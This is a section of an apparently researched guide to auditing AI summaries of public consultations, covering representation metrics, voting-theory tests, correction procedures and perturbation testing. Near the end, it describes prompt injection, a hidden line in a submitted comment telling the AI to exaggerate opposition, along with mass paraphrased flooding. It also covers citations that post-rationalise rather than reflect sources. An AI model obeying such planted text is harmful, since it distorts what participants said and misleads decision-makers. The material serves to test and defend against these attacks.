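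An auditor may learn more from running one prompt on several models than from running ten versions of it on one model. *When Models Disagree* (2026) reports that, in the analysis of public comments, switching models changed the results more than rewording the instructions did. Disagreement between models also helped to identify parts of the record that contained more than one argument, which are good places for a human reviewer to start. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because the study's human annotator often added interpretations that none of the models had offered.

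### Coverage and erasure

Zaghouani proposes scoring each draft statement automatically before people see it. Software first sorts the contributions into clusters of similar views. For each cluster, it finds the clause in the statement that comes closest to any contribution in that cluster, and records how similar the two are. Coverage is the weighted average of these best matches:

coverage = sum of (cluster weight × best similarity) ÷ sum of cluster weights

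Suppose the best similarities for the high-street summary are 0.9 for the supporters, 0.8 for the people worried about trade and 0.5 for the disabled residents. If every cluster has the same weight, coverage is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.73. If clusters are weighted by their number of people, it is 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.86. The summary is the same, but the disabled residents' similarity barely affects the second score. Whoever sets the weights is choosing a definition of fairness, so Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on acceptable limits in advance.

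Erasure measures how far a statement leaves out critiques that someone has marked as important:

erasure = sum of (importance of critique × (1 − best similarity))

If the disabled residents' objection has an importance of 2 and a best similarity of 0.5, it adds 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 to the total. An objection of the same importance with a best similarity of 0.95 adds only 0.1. A third measure, diversity, works like coverage but includes only minority clusters and gives more weight to those that are rare, distinctive or important to participants. The AI would look for the draft with the best balance of predicted support, high coverage and diversity, and low erasure.

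Zaghouani suggests flagging any cluster whose best similarity is below 0.7, but based this number on how sentence encoders typically behave and says it still needs calibrating to human judgement. To calibrate it, organisers could ask people who haven't seen the score to read a cluster and a statement and say whether the statement represents the cluster adequately. They could then set the threshold high enough to catch nearly all the cases these people judge inadequate. The right threshold may differ between questions and languages.

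Calibration won't remove every error. "Removing parking would harm disabled residents" and "Removing parking would not harm disabled residents" share nearly all their words, so a sentence encoder may rate them as very similar. A high score therefore does not prove that the statement represents the cluster's view accurately, though a low score is still a good reason to look at a cluster.

When AI agents stand in for a party's lawmakers and draft its positions, merging minority concerns into a single statement increases coverage but can hide disputes that voters need to know about, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). The paper proposes stating the party's recommendation plainly and listing the points on which its representatives disagree, though this remedy still needs testing. The high-street summary needs something similar. "Residents want a thriving street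 that everyone can reach" touches on all three views but would not help the council decide whether to remove the parking.

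## Testing a short list of opinions with rules from voting theory

Organisers who do not want to blend conflicting views into one text can publish a few of the participants' own comments side by side. Pol.is lists the comments with the most support, and a Deliberative Poll puts a handful of participants' questions to a panel of experts. Such a list can leave out the views of a large group even if participants wrote every item on it.

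Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, point out that choosing comments by agreement is the same problem as electing a committee. Each comment is a candidate, and agreeing with it is a vote for it. Voting theorists have tests for whether a committee ignores part of the electorate, and organisers can apply these tests to the chosen comments.

### Justified representation

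Suppose *n* participants each say which items they approve, and the list has *k* places. A group of *n*/*k* people is big enough to deserve one place. The list satisfies justified representation if every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same item includes somebody who approves an item on the list.

With 100 participants and five places on the list, a group needs 20 people to claim a place. Suppose 60 people approve A1, A2, A3, A4 and A5, another 25 approve only B, and the remaining 15 approve only C. The five most approved items are A1 to A5, but that list fails because B's 25 supporters approve nothing on it. Replacing A5 with B fixes this, since the 60 still have four items and C's 15 supporters are too few to claim one.

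An auditor can run the test in a spreadsheet.

1. Set aside everyone who approves at least one item on the list.
2. For each item that is not on the list, count how many of the remaining people approve it.
3. Divide the largest count by *n*/*k*. The list fails if the result is 1 or more.

The original list scores 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25, and the corrected list scores 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A lower score means that even smaller groups are represented on the list.

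### Questions chosen in real Deliberative Polls

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, audited 12 sessions from three Deliberative Polls, one on US democratic reform and two on AI. In each session, participants submitted between 48 and 293 questions, and moderators picked 7 to 11 of them for the experts.

The researchers did not have each participant's votes on all the questions, so they used a sentence encoder to estimate preferences. They assumed that the closer a question was in meaning to the one a person had submitted, the more that person wanted it. A list failed if, for some large enough group, another question was closer to every member's own question than any listed question was to any member's.

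| How the list was made | Scores across the sessions (lower is better) | Sessions scoring 1 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators' choice | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| Random choice, average of 100 lists | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Optimiser choosing from participants' questions | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4o writing new questions, average of 100 lists | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| Best of GPT-4o's 100 lists | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0 of 12 |

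Three of the moderators' six failures were narrow, with scores between 1.02 and 1.05, but the worst was not. In that session, one unchosen question would have better served a group behind about 60 of the 293 submissions, when 27 submissions were enough for a group to deserve a place among the chosen questions. People who submitted no question were not counted.

The best AI-written list beat the optimiser in three sessions, tied in three and lost in six, including the four largest. A moderator who uses AI should therefore generate several lists and test them instead of accepting the first. Participants may trust a list in their own words more easily. The Stanford platform now calculates the score for any proposed list and shows the moderator whose questions each item resembles.

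The test's weak point is its use of encoders to estimate participants' preferences, which nobody checked with the participants themselves. When the researchers tested the encoders on pairs of questions from the website Quora, the encoders rated a true duplicate as more similar than a non-duplicate about 87% of the time. The scores also varied by encoder. De and colleagues report one optimised list that scored 0.29 with one encoder and 0.86 with another. The list passed both times, but a shift of that size could easily reverse a narrow failure. The test also does not account for good reasons the moderators may have had for their choices, such as leaving out questions the experts could not answer.

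### When most people have voted on few items

In a Pol.is discussion of ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average person voted on about 11. If the software had shown comments at random, only about three people in 1,000 would have voted on any particular pair of comments. The auditor needs that overlap to test whether the supporters of one comment also approve another. Treating missing votes as disapproval would hide support for some comments and exaggerate how many people the list leaves out.

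Organisers can get more from the same number of votes by choosing what people see. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) distinguishes between showing everyone the same ranking and sending different items to different people. Halpern and colleagues proved that if the software fixes in advance which comments each person sees, the number of voters needed to guarantee representation can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the comments could then require about 2,000 times as many voters.

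Their alternative updates a provisional list as votes arrive. The software asks each new participant about every comment on the list and some promising ones that are not on it. It swaps comments when the votes suggest that doing so would raise the list's total score. Each participant adds 1 point for the first listed comment they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. In the earlier example, A5 adds 60 × 1/5 = 12 points and B would add 25, so B replaces A5. C would add 15 points, the same as A4, so the software does not swap again.

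Halpern and colleagues tested this on 13 Pol.is datasets, with each person voting on 20 comments. The best adaptive version met a condition stricter than justified representation in 83% of runs. Choosing the most approved comments failed to meet that condition in 38% of cases, even when everyone's votes were complete. The researchers had to use software to fill in missing votes for these simulations, so a live trial might turn out differently.

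Adaptive selection lets early voters influence what later ones see, and a comment that arrives late may never collect enough votes. A deadline for new comments solves the second problem. The auditor can also check the finished list by asking a random sample about every item on it and the strongest items left off. A list of five fails if at least 20% of participants approve the same omitted item and nothing on the list. If 25% of a sample of 400 do so, the margin of error is about four points, just small enough to show a failure, while a sample of 100 would leave the result in doubt.

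### Why the rule is weak

Justified representation protects a group only if none of its members approves anything on the list. Suppose six of B's 25 supporters also approve A1. The original list, A1 to A5, now passes even though it still leaves out B, because only 19 people approve nothing on it, too few to require a change.

Popular items make the test even easier to pass. If everyone approves "The high street should be pleasant to visit", any list containing that comment satisfies the rule. Halpern and colleagues removed comments with more than 60% approval from their data for this reason. In the original example, A1 and B satisfy the rule even without such a comment, so the other three places could go to comments that nobody supports.

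In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger version called balanced justified representation. It must be possible to assign every participant to one item on the list, with about *n*/*k* people per item, so that every group of *n*/*k* people who approve a common item includes at least one person assigned to an item they approve.

In the example, each item gets 20 people. If the list had only two A items, they would take 40 of the 60 A supporters, leaving the other 20 with a valid complaint. The balanced rule therefore requires at least three A items as well as B. The fifth place is free and could go to C.

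Balance matters when readers will treat the list as a picture of public opinion. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, imagine nine people who share a view and one who holds the opposite. Under the ordinary rule, a list could give the two views equal space, which could badly mislead a reader. Their version of the balanced rule would give nine-tenths of the text to the majority. Under either rule, the four disabled residents in the high-street example could claim a place only on a list of at least 25 items, so an organiser who wants to guarantee them a mention on a shorter list has to do so separately.

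Fish and colleagues used a language model to write a balanced list of statements instead of choosing existing comments. Their procedure looks for a statement that one-fifth of the participants would rate highly, adds it to the list, sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest. It produced five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans on abortion. The researchers then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups, and 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

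### What representation costs in other qualities

A platform may also want its list to be civil, popular or acceptable to both sides. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, measured how much of these qualities a list would lose if it also had to satisfy justified representation. Their data came from Remesh, where people comment and vote on one another's comments, and covered ten questions about campus protests. For each question, they chose eight comments by one of three scores, then chose again with the requirement added.

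| Score used to choose comments | Lists that already passed | People with nothing they approve, before and after | Average loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 30% | 18% → 5% | about 5% |
| Lowest approval among left, centre and right | 50% | 15% → 4% | about 6% |
| Software rating of qualities such as respect and reasoning | 100% | 4% → 2% | about 15% |

The 15% loss was avoidable. Every list chosen by the software rating already met the requirement, so the loss came from the repair method, which first adds comments that represent as many people as possible and only then uses the score. Organisers should test a list before they repair it.

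In theory the loss could be far larger, and an eight-comment list might keep only one-eighth of its best possible score for approval across political groups. But Revel and colleagues proved that the loss is limited when opinion falls into a few camps. If participants form two groups, each with a comment that all its members approve, an eight-comment list can keep at least (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 75% of its best score. In the Remesh data, one or two comments were always enough to satisfy the rule, which helps to explain why the loss was small. It also confirms that the rule requires little, since at least six of the eight places could be filled without regard to it.

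### Comparing selection methods

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared six ways of choosing comments, using Remesh data on protests. No method was best at everything. The table shows the results for the two questions that divided participants most.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most approved comments | Simple to explain | Left as many people unrepresented as a random list, or more |
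| Bridging (highest approval across political groups) | Finds comments that all sides accept | Needs to know people's politics |
| Diversity (widest spread of voting patterns) | Covers the range of opinion with little repetition | Guarantees nothing to any group |
| Justified representation, ordinary or balanced | Represents many people with very few comments | May choose near-duplicates |
| DiverseBJR (balanced, avoiding near-duplicates) | Best compromise for lists of up to about five | No proof that a suitable list always exists |

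The researchers devised DiverseBJR themselves, and two questions are a small test, but the main findings also held on data from a UK virtual citizens' assembly in which participants' approvals were complete. For a list of three comments in a briefing to a minister, a balanced method looks like the best starting point. Bridging makes more sense for finding a proposal that both sides can accept. Hafid and colleagues note that platforms usually build this choice into their software without telling participants.

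### Selection rules that participants can inspect

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) argue that a binding public process should never use a selection method that participants cannot check, however well it performs. They compare such a method to an accurate vote count that nobody can audit. They set seven criteria, including that the method give the same result for the same data, use only evidence that everyone can retrieve, and not interpret the text of an argument. Participants must also be able to rerun the method, challenge the result and change the settings for their own list.

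The proposed rule ranks arguments by how many people endorse them and by the links people make when one argument rebuts or reinforces another. The tests used about 17,000 runs with simulated participants, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would behave. Its lists covered nearly as many of the available reasons as any method could. But when every submission gave reasons, the rule covered no more of them than a random list did. It did better than a random list when some submissions contained no reasons, and it also placed useful arguments nearer the top.

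Coverage still fell from 0.81 to 0.34 when a simulated group of coordinated attackers flooded the process with arguments that all made the same point. Adjusting for the number of authors raised it only to 0.44. Publishing a rule lets participants notice this kind of attack but does not stop it.

A random draw with a published method would be just as easy to check, so organisers need another reason to prefer this rule. The test for justified representation is also easy to check if organisers publish the approvals under codes instead of names, because any participant can then repeat the auditor's count.

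### When an AI infers the approvals

That count is only as reliable as the approvals that go into it. Revel and colleagues did not have complete votes, so they used Remesh's predictions and counted any probability above 0.5 as approval. This cutoff can leave a whole group of supporters out of the count. If the model gives each of 40 people a 45% chance of approving a comment, about 18 of them probably do, but the auditor's table shows none.

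Fish and colleagues checked their model's predictions against real ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 and found an average error of 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. This accuracy is good enough to suggest promising statements, but the average error does not support a guarantee, because a guarantee depends on the largest errors.

Boehmer and colleagues proved that if predictions can be wrong by up to one point, a group may have to accept statements two points worse than the one it deserved, and that no algorithm can guarantee better. With errors of up to three points, the shortfall could be six points, the full range of the scale, which would make the guarantee meaningless. Their simulations gave much better results than this worst case, but an auditor cannot assume that a real model's errors will be as harmless as the simulated ones.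 The audit report should therefore state whether a list passed the test using votes that people cast or votes that a model predicted. If the votes were predicted, the auditor should check with a sample of participants before calling the list representative.

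## How participants check and contest what the AI says they said

An auditor can test whether a summary leaves out a group, but only the person who wrote a comment knows what it meant. Suppose one of the disabled residents in the high-street example writes that she "could not manage" without parking nearby, and the AI's summary mentions residents who would find the change inconvenient. A reviewer comparing the two texts might accept that wording, but the resident would see the mistake at once, because she meant that she could no longer visit the shops.

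A participant can judge only whether the AI has represented her own comment accurately. She might also object to an accurate sentence because she dislikes how her view looks in print. Organisers therefore need a way to refuse challenges as well as grant them.

### From draft to ratification

A full procedure has five steps.

1. Participants see the draft while it can still change, in a language they read easily.
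2. They trace a clause to the contributions behind it, or look up where their own contribution appears.
3. They flag anything that misreads them and explain what they meant.
4. Someone corrects the text, or refuses and records the reason where the participant can read it.
5. The whole group sees the corrected text and accepts or rejects it, which is called ratification.

Recording each refusal to correct the text, a step organisers may be tempted to skip, lets participants tell whether anyone considered their complaint and lets an auditor count how often complaints from one side fail. The final vote protects the other participants, since a correction that satisfies one person may change the views the text attributes to the others.

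### Tracing a clause to its sources

Provenance is a recorded link from each part of an output to the contributions behind it. Zaghouani proposes recording it clause by clause, because one sentence can combine several people's views. Software would split the output into short clauses and score how similar each clause is to every contribution. It would also note where participants had referred to one another, and test for influence by removing likely sources and regenerating the output. A participant might then learn that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced a clause, with a confidence of 0.78, plus or minus 0.09.

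Participants could also start from their own contribution and search for the clauses it influenced. This matters most to people whose views were left out, because they have no clause reflecting their view to click on.

### Why similar wording does not prove influence

A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then find a source that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it is *faithful* only if the document helped to cause the answer. A reader can't tell the two cases apart. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

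van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see how it decides to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. By amplifying the components involved, the researchers made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on its answers. Citing a source and using it therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model.

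The model is small and each question could be answered with a single fact, so the result may not apply to a current model that combines a hundred opinions. But an AI asked about any high street might still write that residents want it to be safe for children, and at least one of a hundred comments would probably resemble that sentence.

The evidence a link needs depends on what the link is for. A genuine comment that supports the clause is enough to show a participant that someone held the view. Organisers who want to tell people that their words shaped the result need evidence that they did, and until they have it, they should label the links "similar contributions" rather than "sources".

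### A proposal for challenge rights

Zaghouani also proposes letting each participant file up to three challenges a round. Each challenge would include the contested clause, the participant's original contribution and an explanation of up to 100 words. The AI would then offer two or three new wordings, and a facilitator would settle any remaining dispute. The target for reviewing a challenge is four hours. The facilitator could also veto the text as a whole, and 20% of active participants could force its reconsideration.

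People from under-represented clusters would get a higher limit, for example:

limit = 3 + 2 × (1 − cluster's share of participants)

In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 participants want a transport plan to require wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". Their share is 0.06, so each of them could file 3 + 2 × (1 − 0.06) = 4.88 challenges, or four if organisers round down. A fourth challenge helps only people who would use the first three, not those who lack the time or confidence to file any. Zaghouani acknowledges that people with more time and digital skill may dominate the challenges.

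Even with a limit of three challenges each, 200 people could file 600. At five minutes per challenge, reviewing them would take 50 hours, so meeting the four-hour target would require about 13 reviewers. The design relies on software to settle most cases. In the example, one of the 12 people challenges the clause and picks a new wording, and the system updates the statement without a facilitator. This is quick, but it lets one person change a statement made on behalf of 200. A facilitator should at least read such changes before the group votes.

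None of this has been tested in a trial yet. Zaghouani estimates that one would need about 750 participants and cost $11,000 to $15,000. It would include versions without the provenance display and versions without the challenges, to find out whether each is worth including. One open question is whether showing people the sources of a statement makes them trust it more or less.

### What Habermolt's users corrected

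Habermolt, a public website, provides some evidence of what people do when they can correct an AI. An AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views, then writes opinions and ranks statements for them, often while they are away. Users can edit or withdraw an opinion, or ask the agent to rewrite it. A weekly email highlights the agent's action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

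*Habermolt* reports that only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, or may never have read it. Organisers could find out by asking a random sample of users to check whether one opinion submitted for them was accurate.

The developers also examined 15 critiques, from 12 exchanges, in which users told their agents what was wrong. Nine of the exchanges ended with a saved revision. The critiques show what users objected to, but not how often agents misrepresent people, because about half of them followed an email that deliberately highlighted risky cases.

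A common complaint was that the agent had turned a qualified view into an absolute one. One agent called AI "essential" infrastructure, and its user changed this to "supporting". Another wrote that something should "always" be exposed, but its user meant "generally", with narrow exceptions for national security. Other users held two positions, and the agent had mentioned only one. One user could not understand the opinion at all and asked for simpler language.

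The agents' instructions are a likely cause of the exaggeration. The developers wanted to avoid bland, balanced summaries, so they told each agent to open with a clear claim and banned "however" and all hedging phrases. They did not test whether relaxing the ban would reduce the exaggeration, though this would be easy. A reviewer who read the instructions before launch might have predicted the problem.

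Asking the AI for a rewrite did not always work. One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The AI acknowledged this in the new version but kept the argument for world government, and the user gave up. In two of the nine saved revisions, users had made substantial edits by hand, so a correction form should let people type their own words.

A correction changes the agent's notes and therefore its future opinions, but not similar opinions it has already given in other discussions. Users would have to find and fix those themselves, and the site's 159 agents had 2,404 opinions, or about 15 each. The site also has no way to distinguish a user who is correcting the agent's mistake from one who has changed their mind, so the developers suggest asking the user. An auditor needs to know which it was, because the AI made no error if the user changed their mind.

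### Checking the AI's reading before leaving the room

People are more likely to check a summary if they are given it while they still remember the conversation. People Powered's *Voice Matters* describes a panel of 30 residents in Derry/Londonderry, Northern Ireland, who met for three days in spring 2025 to discuss community safety. Dembrane, an AI platform, transcribed and summarised the talk at each table. After each day, facilitators shared the findings, handed out printed summaries and corrected misreadings before finalising the text.

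A citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, checked more often. Its 40 members, chosen by lottery and quota, met from March to June 2026 to discuss the city's public spaces, with a phone running Dembrane on each table. *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) reports that members and facilitators reviewed the AI's analysis together after every small-group discussion and edited whatever it had misunderstood. This was especially useful because the groups spoke different languages. The people at the French-speaking tables could notice if the AI had misread them, but one facilitator could not, because she or he knew no French and followed those tables in English translation.

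Neither assembly linked remarks to speakers. In Derry/Londonderry, where people are wary of talking openly about paramilitaries, the organisers found that this made participants feel safer. It also means nobody can trace a sentence in the summary back to one person's words, and a shy participant has to correct the summary in front of the whole table. Linking each sentence to a passage in the table's transcript, without a name, would be a reasonable compromise, although people at the same table might still recognise the speaker. Participants in both places could pause the recording, and an AI summary will miss anything they said while it was paused.

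These cases show that checking in the room is practical. Neither account gives the number of corrections, so they don't show how many errors it catches. Both accounts also come from sympathetic observers. DemocracyNext, which published the Esch account, helped design that assembly, and a co-founder of Dembrane worked alongside the facilitators in both places.

Asking participants to check a finished summary may also involve them too late. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that people learn to reach a shared judgement by sorting their own ideas, and that an AI summary presented as "what you said" takes this work away from them. Facilitators told them that participants lose energy when this happens. They recommend treating the AI's summary as a first draft for participants to question and rewrite. One of the four co-authors co-founded Dembrane,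 which sells a tool for doing this, and their evidence is mostly facilitators' impressions.

*Recommendations & Final Report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026) states that in Esch the members' own worksheets, cards and presentations remained the main source of the recommendations, while the facilitators used AI to compare results and look for patterns. This was a further safeguard, because anyone who doubted the AI's version could compare it with what members had written.

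### Ratification and its limits

Esch also held a formal vote on its final text. Members heard each recommendation read aloud and signalled agreement, a minor concern or a serious objection. The organisers counted minor concerns, but these did not block a recommendation. The assembly would withdraw a recommendation if more than 20% of members (more than eight of 40) had a serious objection.

This is a more demanding test than a simple majority, but members had only one day to review the city administration's comments, revise the text and vote. The draft had 12 recommendations with 80 sub-actions. The administration judged 52 of the sub-actions feasible as written, and groups did no further work on those unless a member raised a concern. That saved time for the harder cases, but a sub-action can be feasible and still not be what members meant.

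Members had to stand up to register a serious objection, and the organisers encouraged them to use objections carefully. Some people will stay seated rather than delay a tired group, and a secret ballot would remove that pressure.

The vote also left out people who had quit. The published list has 42 names and marks six as having withdrawn during the process. If all six left before the vote, at most 36 people could vote, but blocking a recommendation still required nine objections, or 25% of those remaining. Basing the threshold on the number present would account for the withdrawals, but it would not show whether people left because they were busy or because they felt that nobody was listening.

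Even a well-run vote can approve a text because it contains little to object to. Tessler and colleagues warn that choosing statements for endorsement alone could favor short, bland statements in very large groups. The Habermolt developers found signs of this when they compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Two AI judges rated how specific and usable each statement was, from 1 to 5. Habermolt's own method, in which agents write and rank the statements, scored 2.2 and 1.5, while a single prompt asking for specifics scored 3.9 and 2.9.

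The judges also estimated whether each user would feel better represented by the more specific statement than by a plain baseline version, and they disagreed sharply. One judge chose the specific statement in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%. With only ten discussions and no human ratings, it is unclear whether people would reject a more specific text.

### Rival drafts and recorded dissent

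The simplest way to find out whether participants prefer a cautious draft or a specific one is to show them both and let them reject either or both. The Habermas Machine similarly shows participants its initial and revised statements. If most people choose the specific draft, a vote on the cautious one alone would have hidden their preference. Zaghouani would also require every draft to name the conflicts it leaves unresolved.

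Dissenters need a way to record their reasons as well as their votes. Esch's voting record listed the number of concerns and objections for each recommendation, so officials could see that some members had doubts but not why. Organisers can invite each dissenter to add a sentence or two in their own words and publish it beside the recommendation, edited only to remove identifying details. The AI should not summarise these notes, since some dissenters may be objecting to how it summarised their views earlier.

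To reduce fatigue, Zaghouani suggests that a randomly chosen group of participants review the text first. The text would then be revised and put to a vote of the full group, with a minimum turnout. The first group can read slowly, which leaves fewer faults for the others to find. For a long document, organisers could have several small groups each check a different section against its sources.

Organisers should also send the final text to people who left early, and briefly ask them why they left and whether the text misrepresents anything they contributed. Many won't answer, and organisers should not count their silence as consent. An endorsement rate covers only those who voted, so it should appear next to the number who started and the number who left.

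## Finding failures that nobody listed in advance

Participants can correct a summary that misquotes them, but some faults are invisible to any single participant. Scores often miss these faults too, because a score measures only the kind of error its designers had in mind.

BERTScore, a common measure of how close two texts are in meaning, can score a summary that swaps two speakers' positions above an accurate one. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) give a small example in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. A faithful summary scored 0.79, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored 0.72, and an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. When the researchers scored each speaker's part separately, the swapped summary scored 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56. But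 they could design this better measure only because they already knew what was wrong with BERTScore.

### Reading without a checklist

The simplest way to notice a new kind of fault is to read contributions and output side by side, without a form. The reader takes a random sample, writes down anything odd about how the AI handled each contribution, and sorts the notes into types only afterwards. The reader also needs a separate set of extreme cases: the longest and shortest contributions, the angriest, those in another language, and those that matched no theme. An AI might treat a one-line joke as a policy demand or ignore everything after the second page of a letter, and a random sample may not include any contributions that would reveal these faults.

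One reader can get through 100 contributions in a little over three hours, at two minutes each. This kind of reading is poor at catching rare points, which need much larger samples, and slight distortions spread across the whole text. Someone who has read 100 comments probably won't notice that every paragraph makes supporters sound a little more reasonable than opponents.

### Running the system again

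An AI can summarize the same contributions differently each time it runs, and a single run doesn't show how much the summaries vary. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) measured this variation in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* for Reddit Answers, a tool that searches Reddit and writes one answer from what it finds. They sent it 10,000 questions three times each. Two runs drew on exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities and 24.6% of the time for those from small ones. In the large communities, about nine in ten pairs of answers were nearly identical when the posts matched, compared with one in 8,657 when the posts differed, so almost all the variation came from the search.

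An organiser can generate a summary ten times and list the points that appear in some versions but not others. If an objection appears in six of the ten, its inclusion in the published version depends partly on chance, and a person should decide whether it belongs there.

Reruns can also show reviewers which of the AI's decisions to check, which CAT's own probabilities could not do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had a model judge up to 50 times whether each sentence was factually accurate, and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. On the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where that share was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Theme mapping may behave differently, but the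 method is easy to try.

Stable output can still be wrong. A system that ignores the same group every time will look perfectly consistent.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should.

| Change to the contributions | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle their order | The same points get similar weight | Position in the list affects influence |
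| Reword some, keeping the meaning | The same points get similar weight | Style counts for more than content |
| Remove a viewpoint | It disappears or shrinks, and the rest stays put | The text did not depend on those contributions |
| Add some with known content | The new point appears at about the expected weight | The system overlooks unfamiliar or minority points |

The tester first runs the system on the original contributions several times to see how much the output varies without any changes. The tester then makes one change and runs the system the same number of times. Someone who does not know which outputs came from which version should compare the results.

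The altered text also needs checking. *MAWILE* (2026) describes a tool that tests AI evaluators and uses a separate AI agent to confirm that reworded texts meet the tester's requirements. A person should read at least some of these texts too. If a paraphrase turns "could not manage without parking" into "would find it harder", the meaning has changed, so the summary should change as well.

Computing time is a small part of the work in a perturbation test. Zaghouani estimates that removing likely sources and regenerating the text would take 15 minutes for 500 participants and two hours for 5,000. People then have to compare the versions, which takes longer. Someone also has to think of what to change, so perturbation tests work best for checking suspicions that came from open-ended reading.

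### When removing a view changes nothing

Suppose 1,000 residents comment on the plan to remove high-street parking, and 80 of them say that people on late shifts need to park there because the last bus leaves too early. An auditor removes those 80 comments and reruns the system, and the summary does not change.

The auditor should first check whether either version of the summary mentions late shifts. If neither does, the 80 residents made no visible difference to the text. That isn't necessarily unfair, because in a ten-sentence summary that divides space in proportion, 8% of residents would get less than one sentence. The test also doesn't show why the point was omitted. The theme list may not have included it, or the AI may have folded it into a general remark about access.

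If both versions mention late shifts, something other than those 80 contributions can produce the sentence. A few shopkeepers among the other 920 may also have brought up the last bus, or the model may write something similar about any high street. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses the same kind of removal test on information given to a model, with four reruns for each piece removed. The test counts information as having no influence if it reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. The auditor can therefore conclude only that the sentence did not depend on the 80 contributions, not that the AI ignored them.

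One run of each version is too few in either case. Even if ten runs of the original all leave out late shifts, the system might still include them in up to about 26% of runs (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Three further tests would narrow the explanations. The auditor can search the other 920 contributions for the same point and remove any that make it. They can add to the 80 a detail that the model could not guess, such as a made-up bus number and departure time, and see whether it reaches the summary. Or they can add reworded copies of the 80 until the view makes up 16% of contributions, then 24%. If late shifts first appear in the summary at 16%, officials have learned roughly how large a group must be before its view is included, and can decide whether that is acceptable. The auditor must keep the altered contributions in a separate copy so that nobody mistakes a test summary for the real one.

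### A second team with the same contributions

All of these tests rely on the first team's choice of system and its way of dividing the subject into themes. A second team can challenge both, provided it receives the original contributions and the question but not the first team's themes.

*When Models Disagree* compared four models on 1,260 comments about a US rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance payments. All four distinguished support from opposition about equally well, with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. But the average number of themes they sorted the comments into ranged from 137 to 237, and all four put a comment under the same theme only 1.4% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from different names for similar ideas. An agency that checked only support and opposition would have concluded that the models were interchangeable.

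Giving all four models an expert-written list of themes raised full agreement to 29.9%. The paper argues that the list hid differences of interpretation instead of settling them, so the second team should start without one. The teams should also finish their readings before comparing them. A human reader in the study changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing the models' versions, sometimes for good reasons, but the reading was then no longer independent.

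Having a second team analyse the contributions roughly doubles the cost of analysis, though that team could work on only a few hundred of them. If the teams disagree, officials have to go back to the disputed contributions to find out who is right. Even if the teams agree, they may share a fault, such as a biased question or models trained on much the same text.

### Attacks before launch and complaints afterwards

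In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make the system fail. One tester might submit a comment with a hidden line telling the AI to describe opposition as overwhelming. Another might send the same argument in 200 different wordings. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* found that models writing consensus statements were widely vulnerable to planted text, although defences reduced the problem.

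Zaghouani proposes live sessions of this kind, with a pass mark for one of the attacks. Adding paraphrased copies should change fewer than 10% of the top three sources listed for each clause. Software would set suspicious contributions aside, and the people who wrote them could appeal. This matters because a resident who writes "ignore the council's figures" is probably arguing with the council, not attacking the AI. A few skilled people could do a useful round of testing in several days, but they will miss any attack they don't think to try. Organisers also need to repeat the work whenever the model or its instructions change.

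After launch, new faults mostly come to light through complaints. An incident log should record the contribution and output involved, the version of the model and its instructions, who noticed the problem and how, and what was done about it. It should also include mistakes that a reviewer caught in time. Several complaints like one Habermolt user's about the word "always" would point to the instruction that banned hedging, whereas a single one looks like a quibble over a word.

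Staff and people who never took part should also be able to submit complaints, including after publication. Somebody has to read the complaints regularly and have the authority to order a test when several are similar. But people who never saw the summary won't complain about it, so a month with few complaints may mean only that few people read it.

### Why 1,000 contributions are harder to oversee

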